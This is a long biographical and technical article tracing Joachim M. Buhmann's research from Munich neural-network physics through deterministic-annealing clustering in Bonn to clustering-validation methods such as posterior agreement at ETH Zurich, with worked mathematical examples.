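# Joachim M. Buhmann: a career from physics in Munich to machine learning at ETH Zurich

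## Physics in Munich and neural networks in California, 1985 to 1992

Joachim M. Buhmann, born in 1959 in Friedrichshafen in southern Germany, is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and pattern recognition, the automatic discovery of structure in data. He trained as a physicist, became a professor in Bonn in 1992 and moved to ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technical university, in October 2003. Much of his research analyzes data with methods that physicists devised for systems of many interacting particles. He first used those methods on models of the brain.

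Buhmann received his diploma in physics, then the usual first degree in Germany, from the Technical University of Munich in 1985 and his doctorate there in 1988, according to the short profile *Joachim Buhmann*. His doctorate was in theoretical biophysics under Klaus Schulten, according to VideoLectures' *Joachim M. Buhmann*. His 148-page thesis was titled *Neuronale Netzwerke als assoziative Speicher und als Systeme zur Mustererkennung* ("Neural networks as associative memories and as systems for pattern recognition", 1988).

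Schulten (1947–2016) had a doctorate from Harvard and became best known for computer simulations of the molecules in living cells. In Munich his group also worked on neural networks and trained several people who stayed in the field. The University of Illinois' *Former Advisees of K. Schulten* lists Helge Ritter, Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Obermayer alongside Buhmann under Munich doctorates. Schulten later moved to Illinois, and the university's list of his neural network publications includes twelve written with Buhmann between 1985 and 1989. The earliest, from the year of Buhmann's diploma, is a piece on "neuro-cybernetics" and artificial intelligence for *Computerwoche*, a German weekly for the computer trade.

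### Why physicists took up neural networks

A bar magnet works because an enormous number of atoms line up with their neighbours, an effect nobody would predict from studying one atom. Physicists call such effects collective and use statistical mechanics to calculate them. In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield asked whether memory might also be a collective effect, arising among simple interacting neurons although no single neuron holds it. Physicists felt equipped to answer this question because, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks physics roots* remarks, they were used to seeing unexpected phenomena emerge from simpler building blocks. By the time Horner and Kühn (1996) reviewed the subject in *Neural Networks*, physicists had been developing their own theory for about ten years, and the two reviewers were more interested in its relevance to biology than in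 machine learning.

In Hopfield's model each neuron i has a state s_i, which is +1 when the neuron fires and −1 when it is silent. A number w_ij gives the strength of the connection between neurons i and j. It is the same in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. The whole network then has the energy

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where the sum runs over all i and j, and the ½ is there because every pair turns up twice. This is a cost function: a formula that gives every possible answer a number, lower being better. Physicists call it an energy because the same expression describes a magnet, with atoms in place of neurons.

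The neurons change state one at a time. Neuron i adds up its input, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, then fires if the total is positive, falls silent if it is negative, and keeps its current state if it is zero. If this changes the neuron's state, the energy falls by 2|h_i|. Since no step raises the energy and a finite network has finitely many states, the network eventually settles in a state where no single change would lower the energy. To store a pattern ξ, one chooses the connections so that ξ is such a resting state. The simplest choice is w_ij = ξ_i ξ_j, which makes the connection positive between neurons that have the same state in the pattern and negative between neurons that have different states.

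An example with three neurons shows how this works. For the pattern (+1, −1, +1), the connections are w_12 = −1, w_13 = +1 and w_23 = −1. All three pairs contribute +1 to the sum, so the energy is −3. Flipping the first neuron damages the pattern, giving (−1, −1, +1). Two pairs now contribute −1 and one contributes +1, so the energy rises to +1. (Flipping either of the other neurons instead also gives +1.) In the damaged pattern, the second and third neurons each receive an input of zero, so they do not change, and flipping either one would not lower the energy. The first neuron receives an input of (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) = 2, which is positive, so it switches back to +1, restoring the pattern and lowering the energy to −3.

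A network of this kind is an associative memory, which means that its model neurons can recover a whole stored pattern from a damaged or partial version. In the example, the pattern's mirror image (−1, +1, −1) also has energy −3, so the network settles on it if two of the three neurons are wrong. Larger networks store several patterns by adding up their connection strengths, and the patterns then begin to interfere with one another. In the mid-1980s Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated how many patterns a network can store, using mathematics developed for spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull on each other in conflicting directions. For random patterns, recall breaks down at about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or some 140 patterns in a network of a thousand neurons. Results like this persuaded many physicists that neural networks belonged to physics.

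Statistical mechanics also has a standard way to treat noise. Suppose a neuron follows its input only with a certain probability, and that this probability falls as a "temperature" T rises. Over a long time the network then visits each state s with probability

P(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all states and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Gibbs distribution, a rule from statistical physics that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(−cost/temperature). In the three-neuron network at T = 1, the stored pattern has a probability of 47 per cent, its mirror image has the same, and the six damaged states share the remaining 5 per cent. At T = 4 the damaged states together take just over half. Noise on this account blurs a memory, though in larger networks a little of it is useful, because it shakes the network out of false resting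 states that mix several patterns. Deterministic annealing, the optimisation method of Buhmann's Bonn years, starts from the same formula.

### More lifelike neurons, with noise

Biologists objected that real neurons build up a voltage, send out brief spikes and recover, rather than simply switching between two states. Gerstner (1990), in "Associative Memory in a Network of 'Biological' Neurons", called the assumptions of the Hopfield model "highly artificial" and examined what happens when more realistic cells replace the two-state ones. Buhmann and Schulten had tackled much the same problem four years earlier, in "Associative recognition and storage in a model network of physiological neurons" (1986).

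Their model cells follow known physiology closely, as Buhmann and Schulten explain in a companion chapter, *A Physiological Neural Network as an Autoassociative Memory* (1986). The model tracks the voltage of each cell, the current along its outgoing fibre (the axon) and the strength of each synapse, the contact through which one cell acts on another, rather than giving each neuron a single two-valued state. The voltages change within milliseconds. The synapses change within about a tenth of a second, following a modified version of the rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, under which a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Buhmann and Schulten took that time scale from a 1981 proposal by Christoph von der Malsburg, a German physicist turned neuroscientist. Synapses this fast can change while the network is still working on a pattern,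 whereas in Hopfield's scheme learning comes first and the connections stay fixed during recall.

Hopfield's guarantee that the network comes to rest depends on an energy formula that requires two-state neurons with fixed, symmetric connections. The more realistic network had no such guarantee, so its behavior had to be studied by simulation. In the simulations of 1986, which had no noise, it managed the tasks already familiar from the simpler models. This result mattered to the field because it meant that associative memory did not depend on the simplified neuron. Theorists later explained that, for patterns that do not change in time, the exact statistics of the spikes make no difference, and the various associative networks all give basically the same results. Physicists say that such models belong to one universality class.

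In their next paper, "Influence of noise on the function of a 'physiological' neural network" (1987), Buhmann and Schulten added random fluctuations to the voltage of each cell and compared the network with its noise-free version. The noisy network did better, learning from inputs that arrived at a lower frequency while its neurons fired less often on average. One possible explanation is that random fluctuations sometimes push a cell's voltage over the firing threshold when the input alone would leave it just short. Weak inputs then produce some spikes, which a Hebbian synapse needs in order to change. Noise thus widens the range of signals from which this network can learn, whereas in the Gibbs picture it mostly reduces accuracy.

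Two further observations in the paper deserve more caution. The first is that the electrical activity of the noisy network looked much like recordings from real nervous tissue. Irregular firing is weak evidence for a model, however, because almost any network with random voltages will fire irregularly. The second concerns phase space, the abstract space in which each point represents a complete state of the network. A network with many cells has a phase space with at least as many dimensions, and in principle its activity could wander through all of them. Once the network had stored patterns, its activity stayed within a region of lower effective dimension. The memory appears as a restriction on where the activity can go, which is perhaps the lifelike model's closest equivalent to Hopfield's resting states.

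Noise had another use in a model from the same year. A Hopfield network settles into one pattern and stays there, so it cannot reproduce a melody or any other series of patterns. The usual remedy is to make the connections asymmetric, so that neuron i acts on neuron j more strongly than j acts on i. The energy argument then fails, and each pattern can push the network on to the next. But the network must stay in each pattern for a while, or the patterns blend together. Earlier proposals relied on synapses that respond with a delay or change their strength over time, and J. Leo van Hemmen and his co-authors, from the same physics department in Munich, went on to analyse networks with a broad spread of signal delays. In *Noise-driven temporal association in neural networks*, Buhmann and Schulten found that such synapses were unnecessary, because noise itself could move their network from one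 pattern to the next.

Buhmann and Schulten found that this random process produces accurate timing only in a sufficiently large network. A few noisy neurons make the step at unpredictable moments, but over many neurons the random contributions largely cancel, and their relative size shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N neurons. They studied the network's behaviour by Monte Carlo simulation, running the random process many times on a computer, and with a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution drifts and spreads. For an infinitely large network they could use a Liouville equation, which describes only the drift. The neurons in this model are again simple two-state ones, which makes the mathematics possible, but the results do not show that the lifelike network of 1986 could recall sequences in the same way.

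The remaining Munich papers develop the topics named in the title of his thesis. One, from 1988, covers the use of fast synapses for invariant pattern recognition, which means recognising a pattern after it has been shifted or otherwise transformed. Two more, written with Schulten and Robert Divko, another of Schulten's doctoral students, deal with how much information an associative memory can hold and with sparse coding, in which only a small share of the neurons is active in each pattern.

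### Los Angeles and Livermore

After completing his doctorate in 1988, Buhmann went to the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles, first as a research associate and then as a research assistant professor. Both short biographies give him three years there. He then worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre in northern California, until he left for a professorship in Bonn in 1992. He joined Livermore in 1991 according to *Joachim Buhmann*, and spent 1991 there according to VideoLectures. Neither biography gives months, so he may have left USC at the end of 1990 or during 1991.

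Von der Malsburg, whose fast synapses Buhmann had built into the Munich model, had moved to USC in 1987 from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen. Buhmann's papers from these years move from memory towards perception, and rhythm links the two subjects. In 1989 he published "Oscillations and low firing rates in associative memory neural networks", on the collective rhythms of large networks of spiking neurons. A year later he, DeLiang Wang and von der Malsburg worked on how an associative memory can segment an input that contains more than one stored pattern.

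### Neurons that fire in step

The same difficulty affects vision in general. Suppose the eye sees a red disc next to a green square. Some neurons respond to red, others to green, curved edges or corners, and all of them are active together. We can't tell from a list of active neurons that the red goes with the curve and the green with the corners. To divide the scene into objects, a task known as segmentation, the visual system needs some way to mark which responses belong to which object.

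Von der Malsburg's answer was that neurons responding to parts of one object fire in step with each other and out of step with the neurons that respond to another object. von der Malsburg and Schneider (1986), in *A Neural Cocktail-Party Processor*, had already put this idea into a working model, named after the feat of following one voice in a crowded room. In 1992, von der Malsburg and Buhmann's "Sensory segmentation with coupled neural oscillators" applied the same principle in a fairly concrete circuit, loosely modelled on the cortex, in which the connections between neurons do the grouping.

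The circuit is an array of units, each of which detects one local feature at one place in the image. Each unit is an oscillator, meaning its activity rises and falls rhythmically, and a connection between two units tends to synchronise their rhythms. The connections follow the Gestalt laws, rules that psychologists drew up early in the twentieth century to describe how people group what they see. Units that cover overlapping patches of the image are connected whatever feature they detect, which links different cues, such as colour and texture, at one spot. Units that respond to the same quality at different positions are also connected, which links a red patch to other red patches.

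With only these connections, the rhythms would spread from unit to unit until the whole array pulsed together, in effect representing a single object. Inhibitory connections, through which active units damp the activity of others, prevent this. They also determine how finely the network divides the scene.

The correlation between pairs of units gives the circuit's answer. It is +1 when two signals rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. In the simulations, signals were correlated within a segment and anticorrelated between segments. The circuit could handle several segments at once and combine different cues. However, any scheme of this kind separates segments less clearly as their number grows, because three or more signals cannot all be perfect opposites of one another. If k signals are all equally out of step, the correlation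 between any two of them cannot fall below −1/(k − 1), which is −½ for three segments and −⅙ for seven.

Von der Malsburg and Buhmann tested the circuit on synthetic inputs. These tests were enough to show that the mechanism works when the features in a scene fall into groups by nearness and similarity, the properties built into the connections. Photographs are much harder because they contain shadows and half-hidden objects. They claimed only that the model had the potential to handle hierarchical structure, such as a face that is one object and also contains eyes and a mouth.

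The model was timely because in 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues had reported rhythmic responses in the visual cortex of cats that synchronized across distant columns of cells, depending on global properties of what the animal was shown. Those early recordings also used artificial stimuli. Later experiments with natural images fit the idea that the brain uses synchrony to tell one object from another, but neuroscientists still disagree, at times sharply, about how far it does so.

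## Professor in Bonn and clustering methods from statistical physics, 1992 to 2003

Buhmann held the chair of practical computer science (*praktische Informatik*) at the University of Bonn from 1992 to 2003, according to VideoLectures. German universities use that name for the branch of computer science covering software and algorithms rather than theory and hardware. A University of Bonn (1998) report on its computer science institute lists him on the institute's board. His group worked on clustering, image segmentation and computer vision. From 1995 he also did committee work for DAGM, the German Association for Pattern Recognition.

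Buhmann's main collaborator in Bonn was Thomas Hofmann, who took his doctorate there in 1997 with the thesis *Data Clustering and Beyond*. Hofmann went on to MIT and Berkeley, then to professorships at Brown University and in Darmstadt, and in 2006 to Google. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Thomas Hoffmann*, he became a full professor at ETH Zurich in April 2014, which made him Buhmann's colleague again. Jan Puzicha and Hansjörg Klock also wrote papers with Buhmann in the Bonn years. Near the end of his time in Bonn, Buhmann became host to Anil Jain of Michigan State University, whose textbook *Algorithms for Clustering Data* was a standard work in the field. The Humboldt Foundation gives 1 August 2003 as the start of Jain's funding, two months before Buhmann moved to Zurich.

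### Why a direct search gets stuck

Clustering means sorting data into groups of similar items without knowing the groups in advance. A computer can only do this once somebody has decided what makes one grouping better than another, and the usual way to decide is to write down a cost function. Suppose each data point x_i has coordinates and each of K groups has a centre y_k. A common cost is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their groups:

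E = Σ_i Σ_k M_ik ‖x_i − y_k‖²

Here M_ik is 1 if point i belongs to group k and 0 if it does not. Trying every grouping is infeasible because N points can be assigned to K groups in K^N ways. For 4,000 points and four groups, that number has more than 2,400 digits.

The standard shortcut, K-means, alternates between assigning every point to the nearest centre and moving every centre to the average of its points. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so the procedure eventually stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. For example, the points (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1) are the corners of a rectangle, and we want to split them into two groups. The sensible solution pairs the two points on the left and the two on the right, with centres at (0,½) and (4,½) and a total squared distance of 1. But if the centres start at (2,0) and (2,1), each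 bottom corner is at squared distance 4 from the lower centre and 5 from the upper one, so it is assigned to the lower centre. The top corners are likewise assigned to the upper centre. Both centres are already at the averages of their points, so the procedure stops with a total squared distance of 16.

Real data sets have many such traps. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, reviews the usual remedies, including repeated runs from different starting points and rules of thumb for splitting and merging groups. These often help, but the user is still unsure whether another run would have found a better solution.

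### Deterministic annealing

Metalworkers anneal metal by heating it and letting it cool slowly, which gives the atoms time to settle into an arrangement of low energy. Simulated annealing copies this on a computer. The program makes random changes to the grouping and sometimes accepts one that makes the grouping worse, but less and less often as the "temperature" falls. In theory it finds the best answer, provided the temperature falls no faster than one over the logarithm of the number of steps. That is too slow for most users, because each halving of the temperature squares the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a million million.

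Deterministic annealing cools slowly, as simulated annealing does, but computes averages under the Gibbs distribution directly instead of estimating them through random moves. Kenneth Rose, Eitan Gurewitz and Geoffrey Fox published clustering by deterministic annealing in 1990, before Buhmann worked on the subject, and he and his co-authors cited them for it. Rose developed the method further in his Caltech thesis. Their basic procedure runs as follows.

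At a given temperature T, with β = 1/T, every point belongs to every group with some probability:

p(k|x) = exp(−β‖x − y_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−β‖x − y_j‖²)

A point at squared distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another belongs to the nearer centre with probability 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.99 at β = 5.

The program then moves each centre to the weighted average of all the points, using these probabilities as weights:

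y_k = Σ_i p(k|x_i) x_i / Σ_i p(k|x_i)

It repeats the two calculations until the centres stop moving, lowers the temperature a little, and starts again from the current centres. As T approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the procedure turns into K-means, which Rose calls a "zero temperature" method. In K-means, a point influences only the nearest centre, so the centres cannot move towards a better arrangement further away.

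The rectangle shows what the cooling achieves. At high temperature every point pulls almost equally on both centres, and both end up in the middle, at (2,½), wherever they began. They stay together until T falls to 8. Below that, the slightest nudge drives them apart to the left and right, and each comes to rest at a distance m from the middle, where

m = 2 tanh(4m/T)

At T = 4 this gives m = 1.92, close to the final value of 2. A split into top and bottom would need a temperature below ½, because the points spread much less in that direction, and by then the centres have already settled on the good answer. The equation has the same form as the one in the simplest physical theory of a magnet, with T = 8 corresponding to the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism. Rose therefore calls the splits phase transitions.

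In larger data sets, the splits continue as the temperature falls, from a few coarse groups to many fine ones, and form a tree. Hofmann and Buhmann (1996) studied how to learn such trees in *Inferring Hierarchical Clustering Structures by Deterministic Annealing*. Many earlier methods grew a tree branch by branch and then pruned it, so an early mistake affected every branch below it. Hofmann and Buhmann aimed to evaluate the tree as a whole and fit it by annealing.

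Deterministic annealing does not guarantee the best solution. At high temperature the smoothed objective function has, under mild assumptions, a single minimum, which the program finds and then follows as the temperature falls. If a better solution appears elsewhere, the program can miss it. The method gives up the theoretical guarantee of simulated annealing for a practical running time, although it is still slower than a single run of K-means because it repeats much the same work at every temperature.

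### Charging for the size of the codebook

Buhmann's first contribution of his own concerned the number of groups. The cost function above cannot determine this number, because adding a centre never raises the lowest possible cost, and with one centre per point the cost is zero. Engineers had met the same problem in vector quantization, a data compression method that replaces many data points with a few representative points at a measured loss of accuracy. Sender and receiver share a list of these representatives, the codebook, and the sender transmits only the number of the entry that fits best. A longer codebook gives smaller errors but needs more bits. In *Entropy constrained vector quantization*, Chou, Lookabaugh and Gray (1989) looked for the codebook with the smallest average error at a fixed entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits that an efficient code uses for each entry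 number.

Buhmann and Kuhnel (1993), in *Vector quantization with complexity costs*, turned this into a general scheme in which the user can choose what to charge for. An earlier version, *Complexity optimized vector quantization*, came out of Livermore and the Munich physics department, so the idea predates the Bonn chair. The cost function is

E = Σ_i Σ_k M_ik (‖x_i − y_k‖² + λ C_k(p_k))

where p_k is the share of the data in group k, C_k is the complexity charge and λ sets how heavily it counts against accuracy. If C_k = 1/p_k, the charges within a group add up to the same amount whatever its size, so every group costs a flat fee. This is K-means with a price on each additional centre. If C_k = −log p_k, the charge corresponds to the length of an efficient code. With logarithms to base 2, an entry that stands for half the data costs one bit, and an entry that stands for one point in 1,024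 costs ten.

Under the logarithmic charge the soft assignments become

p(k|x) ∝ p_k^(λβ) exp(−β‖x − y_k‖²)

so that large groups attract more than small ones. When λβ = 1, a point midway between a group with 90 per cent of the data and a group with 10 per cent belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In this special case the formula matches the "mass-constrained clustering" that Rose (1991), in *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, had reached by another route.

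The calculation now also determines the size of the codebook. The program starts with a single centre, splits it, recomputes the positions and shares, and keeps the split if the free energy has fallen. (A system at a fixed temperature minimises its free energy, −T log Z, just as a system without noise minimises its energy.) It continues until no split lowers the free energy. In *Central and Pairwise Data Clustering by Competitive Neural Networks*, Buhmann and Hofmann tried this on 4,000 artificial points from four bell-shaped sources, with the logarithmic charge and λ = 0.4. The centres spread almost evenly over the data. This is a good result for compression, but it also means that the "optimal number of clusters" in these papers is the number that best balances distortion against complexity for the λ the user has chosen, which may differ from the number of sources that produced the data.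 Buhmann later worked in Zurich on how to tell whether clusters are real.

Buhmann and Kuhnel tested the method on image compression. They converted grey-level pictures into wavelet coefficients, which describe a picture as coarse averages plus finer and finer corrections, and quantized those coefficients. In the example that Buhmann and Hofmann show, a picture of 128 by 128 pixels shrinks by a factor of 24.5, from about 16,400 bytes to fewer than 700. The signal-to-noise ratio of the restored picture was 30.1 decibels with the entropy charge and 27.1 with K-means, which corresponds to typical errors of about 8 and 11 levels on a scale of 256 grey levels. The K-means errors were also concentrated along edges, where people notice them most.

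A gain of three decibels is large, but it was measured on one small picture, and K-means is a weak baseline because it ignores code length. Part of the gain comes from the entropy penalty, which Chou and colleagues had already introduced. The new scheme's main advantage is its generality, since one formula covers K-means, its soft version, entropy-constrained quantization and some neural networks. In the network version, the units compete for each input and only the winning unit responds.

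The scheme also covers noisy transmission. If interference turns entry 5 into entry 6, the damage is small as long as neighbouring entries stand for similar data, so Buhmann and Hofmann added the expected damage to the cost function. The codebook then becomes ordered, much like the self-organising maps of the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen. Buhmann's old supervisor Schulten, with Obermayer and Erwin, had found in 1992 that Kohonen's rule does not follow from any energy function. Buhmann and Hofmann's version does, and it has a criterion for when to stop adding units. Their later paper *Robust Vector Quantization by Competitive Learning* trains codebooks to withstand both interference and the loss of entries, and tests them on teleconferencing material.

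### Clustering without coordinates

All of this assumes that the data have coordinates, which many data do not. A biologist can measure how much two protein sequences differ, but there is no obvious space in which a protein is a point, and no obvious meaning to the average of ten proteins. Pairwise clustering uses only the dissimilarity D_ij between each pair of items. Its cost function, leaving out the complexity charge, is

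E = Σ_k (1/(2n_k)) Σ_i Σ_j M_ik M_jk D_ij

where n_k is the number of items in group k. Each item thus contributes half its average dissimilarity to the members of its own group. When the dissimilarities are squared distances, this gives the same values as the cost function with centres. For the rectangle it is again 1 for the left–right grouping and 16 for the other, although no centre appears in the formula.

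Dividing by n_k also keeps the best grouping the same when a constant c is added to every dissimilarity, including that of an item to itself, because the cost function rises by Nc/2 for every grouping. Without the division, the increase would depend on the sizes of the groups, and an arbitrary choice of zero point would favour some groupings over others. Hofmann, Puzicha and Buhmann (1997) derived their cost functions systematically from invariance requirements.

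Annealing is much harder here because there are no centres that would let each point be assigned to a group independently of the others. The right group for one protein depends on which other proteins are in it, and the exact averages would require a sum over all K^N groupings. Buhmann and Hofmann used the usual solution from physics, the mean-field approximation, in which each atom of a magnet responds to the average state of the others rather than their actual, fluctuating states. They replaced the true cost with a simpler one, Σ M_ik ε_ik, in which the items don't interact, and chose the numbers ε_ik to give the best lower bound on Z, the sum in the Gibbs formula. For large groups, ε_ik is the average dissimilarity between item i and the members of group k, minus half the average dissimilarity among those members. If the dissimilarities are squared distances, ε_ik is exactly the squared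 distance from item i to the group's centre.

The probabilities then follow as before, p(k|i) ∝ exp(−βε_ik). But ε_ik depends on which items are probably in the group, so the program has to calculate the costs and probabilities from each other in turn until they are consistent. Several sets of values may be consistent, and the approximation also ignores the tendency of particular items to move between groups together. Slow cooling makes a good solution likely but, again, does not guarantee one.

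Buhmann and Hofmann applied the same mathematics to multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities as well as possible. Analysts usually compute the positions first and look for clusters afterwards, so any distortion in the positions carries over into the clusters. The Bonn method computes both together. The full account, "Pairwise Data Clustering by Deterministic Annealing", appeared in a leading pattern recognition journal in 1997 and covered subjects including protein analysis and texture segmentation. Hofmann and Buhmann (1997) published a one-page correction in the next issue.

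### Dividing images by texture

Buhmann had already worked on segmentation with coupled oscillators in California, and in Bonn he treated it as a clustering problem. Grass, bark and woven cloth can have the same average brightness, so a program that compares single pixels cannot separate them. Hofmann and colleagues instead compared small regions of the image, using statistical tests that measure how plausible it is that two regions show the same texture. They used the test results as dissimilarities and grouped the regions by pairwise clustering. They evaluated the algorithms on a large collection of images in the style of the Brodatz album, a book of texture photographs that was standard in the field. Such images have an agreed correct segmentation, which makes results easy to score, but their even patches of texture are simpler than most photographs.

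The main practical obstacle is the number of comparisons. N items form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 134 million pairs, and doubling its width and height multiplies that number by about sixteen. Hofmann and colleagues therefore compared each region with only a small selection of others. In related work on active data clustering, Hofmann and Buhmann designed a program that selects which dissimilarities to collect next, based on how much they would help determine the grouping. This matters most when each comparison requires money or laboratory time.

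Geoffrey Fox, who had helped to introduce deterministic annealing in 1990, cited the Bonn work in a talk at Indiana University (Fox, 2011). His references include the pairwise clustering paper and a paper by Klock and Buhmann that applies annealing to multidimensional scaling.

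## Research at ETH Zurich since 2003

Buhmann moved to ETH Zurich in October 2003 as a full professor of computer science. His field there was Information Science and Engineering, according to VideoLectures, and he led the Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning group, part of the Institute for Machine Learning in the computer science department. ML Anthology lists his papers on peptide sequencing, tracing neurons through electron microscope images and planning crop management over many seasons (*Buhmann, Joachim M*), and one on microplastic fibres (*Buhmann, Joachim*). Andreas Krause and David Basin, professors in the same department, appear repeatedly among the co-authors.

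Much of this work concerns how to tell whether the groups found by a clustering program are real. Such a program returns groups whatever data it receives. K-means, if set to find five groups in randomly scattered points, will return five. The complexity costs from Buhmann's Bonn years did not solve this problem. He wanted a test that would separate structure from noise without knowing the right answer.

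### Clustering the data twice

Programs that learn from labelled examples are easy to check by holding back some of the examples and counting how many the program gets right. Clustering has no labels, so *Stability-Based Model Selection* (Lange, Braun et al., 2002), which Buhmann co-wrote while still in Bonn, instead compares the result with a clustering of a second sample from the same source. If the groups are real, they should appear in both samples.

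Their program splits the data at random into two equal halves and clusters each half separately. The two results cover different items, so the program uses the groups from the first half to train a classifier, which assigns new items to known groups. After K-means, for example, the classifier sends each new item to the nearest centre. Every item in the second half then has one label from the classifier and one from the clustering of its own half. The instability is the share of these items whose two labels differ. Group numbers are arbitrary, so the program first pairs up the groups to give the fewest differences. It averages the instability over many random splits. The halves must not overlap, because shared items would make the two clusterings look more alike than they are.

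The raw share of disagreements is misleading when the number of groups varies, because random labels disagree on about half the items when there are two groups and on about nine-tenths when there are ten. Lange and colleagues therefore divide by the disagreement of random labels, so a raw value of 0.3 becomes 0.6 for two groups but 0.33 for ten. They then choose the number of groups with the lowest result.

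In one test the data formed three rings. Path-based clustering can separate them because it joins items through chains of close neighbours, whereas k-means cannot because it forms compact, round groups. Used with path-based clustering, the stability measure correctly indicated three groups, while three rival methods failed because they had built-in assumptions about the groups' shape. K-means was also much less stable than path-based clustering on these data, so the measure indicated the better algorithm as well as the right number of groups.

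The medical test used gene activity in 72 leukaemia samples: 25 of acute myeloid leukaemia, 38 of the B-cell form of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and 9 of its T-cell form. Lange and colleagues kept the 100 genes whose activity varied most and ran K-means without the diagnoses. Three groups were the most stable choice, and they matched the three diagnoses for 66 of the 72 samples. Two groups were about equally stable and matched the coarser division into myeloid and lymphoblastic for 62 samples. Only one of the rival methods also chose three groups. The match with the diagnoses is impressive, but the evidence for three groups over two is weaker, since their stability was so similar and each half of the data contained only 36 samples.

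Lange, Roth and colleagues recommended the measure as a general tool in the journal version, *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004). Theorists were less sure. Von Luxburg (2010) explains in an overview that choosing the most stable number of groups had become popular, but the theory was so technical that non-experts struggled to interpret it. She had co-written one of the critical papers, "A sober look at clustering stability" (2006), with Shai Ben-David and Dávid Pál. They showed that, with enough data, stability depends mainly on whether the cost function has a single best solution, which can be true even when the number of groups is wrong.

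Suppose the data form three clouds of points, two of them close together. K-means set to find two groups merges the close pair every time, so the result is very stable. Lange and colleagues had seen a mild form of this in their own tests, where two groups also scored well on data generated from three sources. In the extreme case of a single group, every new sample gives exactly the same result, which carries no information.

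### Approximate answers as a code

Buhmann (2010), in *Information theoretic model validation for clustering*, conceded that the foundations of the stability method were "still controversially debated", and thanked Ben-David for discussions. He kept the second sample but also gave credit for detail. His argument, approximation set coding, starts from the fact that noisy data rarely single out one best answer. For a cost function R and a sample X, he collects all the answers whose cost is within a margin γ of the lowest:

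C_γ(X) = { c : R(c, X) ≤ min R + γ }

When the margin γ is 0, the set usually contains one answer, which a little noise can replace with another. When γ is very large, the set contains every possible answer, whatever the data. Buhmann found a useful margin between these extremes by using Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon had shown how many messages a sender can transmit reliably through a noisy channel. The number is limited because the codewords must differ enough for the receiver to distinguish them despite the noise. In Buhmann's version, the sets of approximate answers are the codewords, and the differences between two samples are the noise.

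In this scheme, the sender and receiver both have the first sample, X′, and a list of ways to renumber its items. Each renumbering is one possible message and gives its own set of approximate answers. The sender picks a renumbering and passes it to a third party, who draws a fresh sample, X″, renumbers its items the same way and gives only the result to the receiver. The receiver works out the approximate answers for this new sample and looks for the renumbering of X′ whose answers overlap most with these. If the sets of answers are small and still overlap well, the sender can choose from a long list of messages without the receiver confusing them.

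Buhmann's bound makes this exact. If M is the number of possible renumberings, and C′ and C″ are the two sets of approximate answers, then the scheme can carry

I = log( M |C′ ∩ C″| / (|C′| |C″|) )

The receiver's chance of error is at most the number of messages on the list times exp(−I). If M = 1,000, two sets of 100 answers that share 90 give log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. Two sets of 10 that share 5 give log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, so the smaller sets are more informative even though a smaller fraction of their answers overlap. Two sets of one answer each that do not match give no information. The best γ maximizes I, and the same number can be used to rank different cost functions. For n items in k equal groups and no noise, the limit is n log₂ k bits, which is 200 bits for 100 items in four groups.

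### Posterior agreement

Counting all the answers within a margin is impractical for real problems. Buhmann therefore replaced the sharp boundary with the weights of the Gibbs distribution, as he had done in deterministic annealing. Each answer counts as exp(−βR) instead of as one or zero, and the inverse temperature β takes over the job of γ. The size of a set becomes the sum Z from the Gibbs formula, and the overlap becomes a sum of products of weights. With the number of possible answers, |C|, in place of the number of renumberings, I turns into

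log( |C| Σ_c p(c|X′) p(c|X″) )

Posterior agreement is Buhmann's score for an algorithm, based on how much the probabilities it assigns to answers overlap on two data samples from the same source. In theory, one averages this score over many pairs of samples. In *Posterior Agreement for Large Parameter-Rich Optimization Problems*, Buhmann, Dumazert and colleagues (2018) define the capacity of a cost function as the highest average score that any value of β can give.

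An example with four possible answers shows how the score behaves. If both samples give each answer a probability of ¼, they agree perfectly but don't favor any answer. The sum is ¼, and the score is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If both give (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the sum is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 and the score is log₂ 2.08, about 1.06 bits. If the second sample gives the 0.7 to a different answer, the sum falls to 0.16 and the score to about −0.64 bits. The score reaches its maximum of 2 bits when both samples give the same answer a probability of 1.

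To see how the score determines the temperature, suppose the cost function gives the four answers the values (0, 1, 5, 5) on the first sample and (1, 0, 5, 5) on the second. The first two answers are better than the others on both samples, but their order is reversed. At β = 0 all four answers are equally likely and the score is 0. At β = 3 the best answer on each sample has a probability of about 95 per cent, and the score is −1.47. The score peaks at about 0.72 bits near β = 0.7, where the best answer on each sample has a probability of 64 per cent and the second-best has 32 per cent. The data can rule out the last two answers but not show which of the first two is better, and at the best temperature both of those keep a substantial probability. Simply minimising the cost function would select a different answer on each sample.

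The same method can be used to choose between models that differ in their number of groups or their cost function. The user finds the best β for each model and keeps the model with the highest score. More groups allow more possible answers, which raises the highest attainable score, but they also give noise more ways to change the result. A single group, which would trivially win if only stability counted, scores log 1 = 0.

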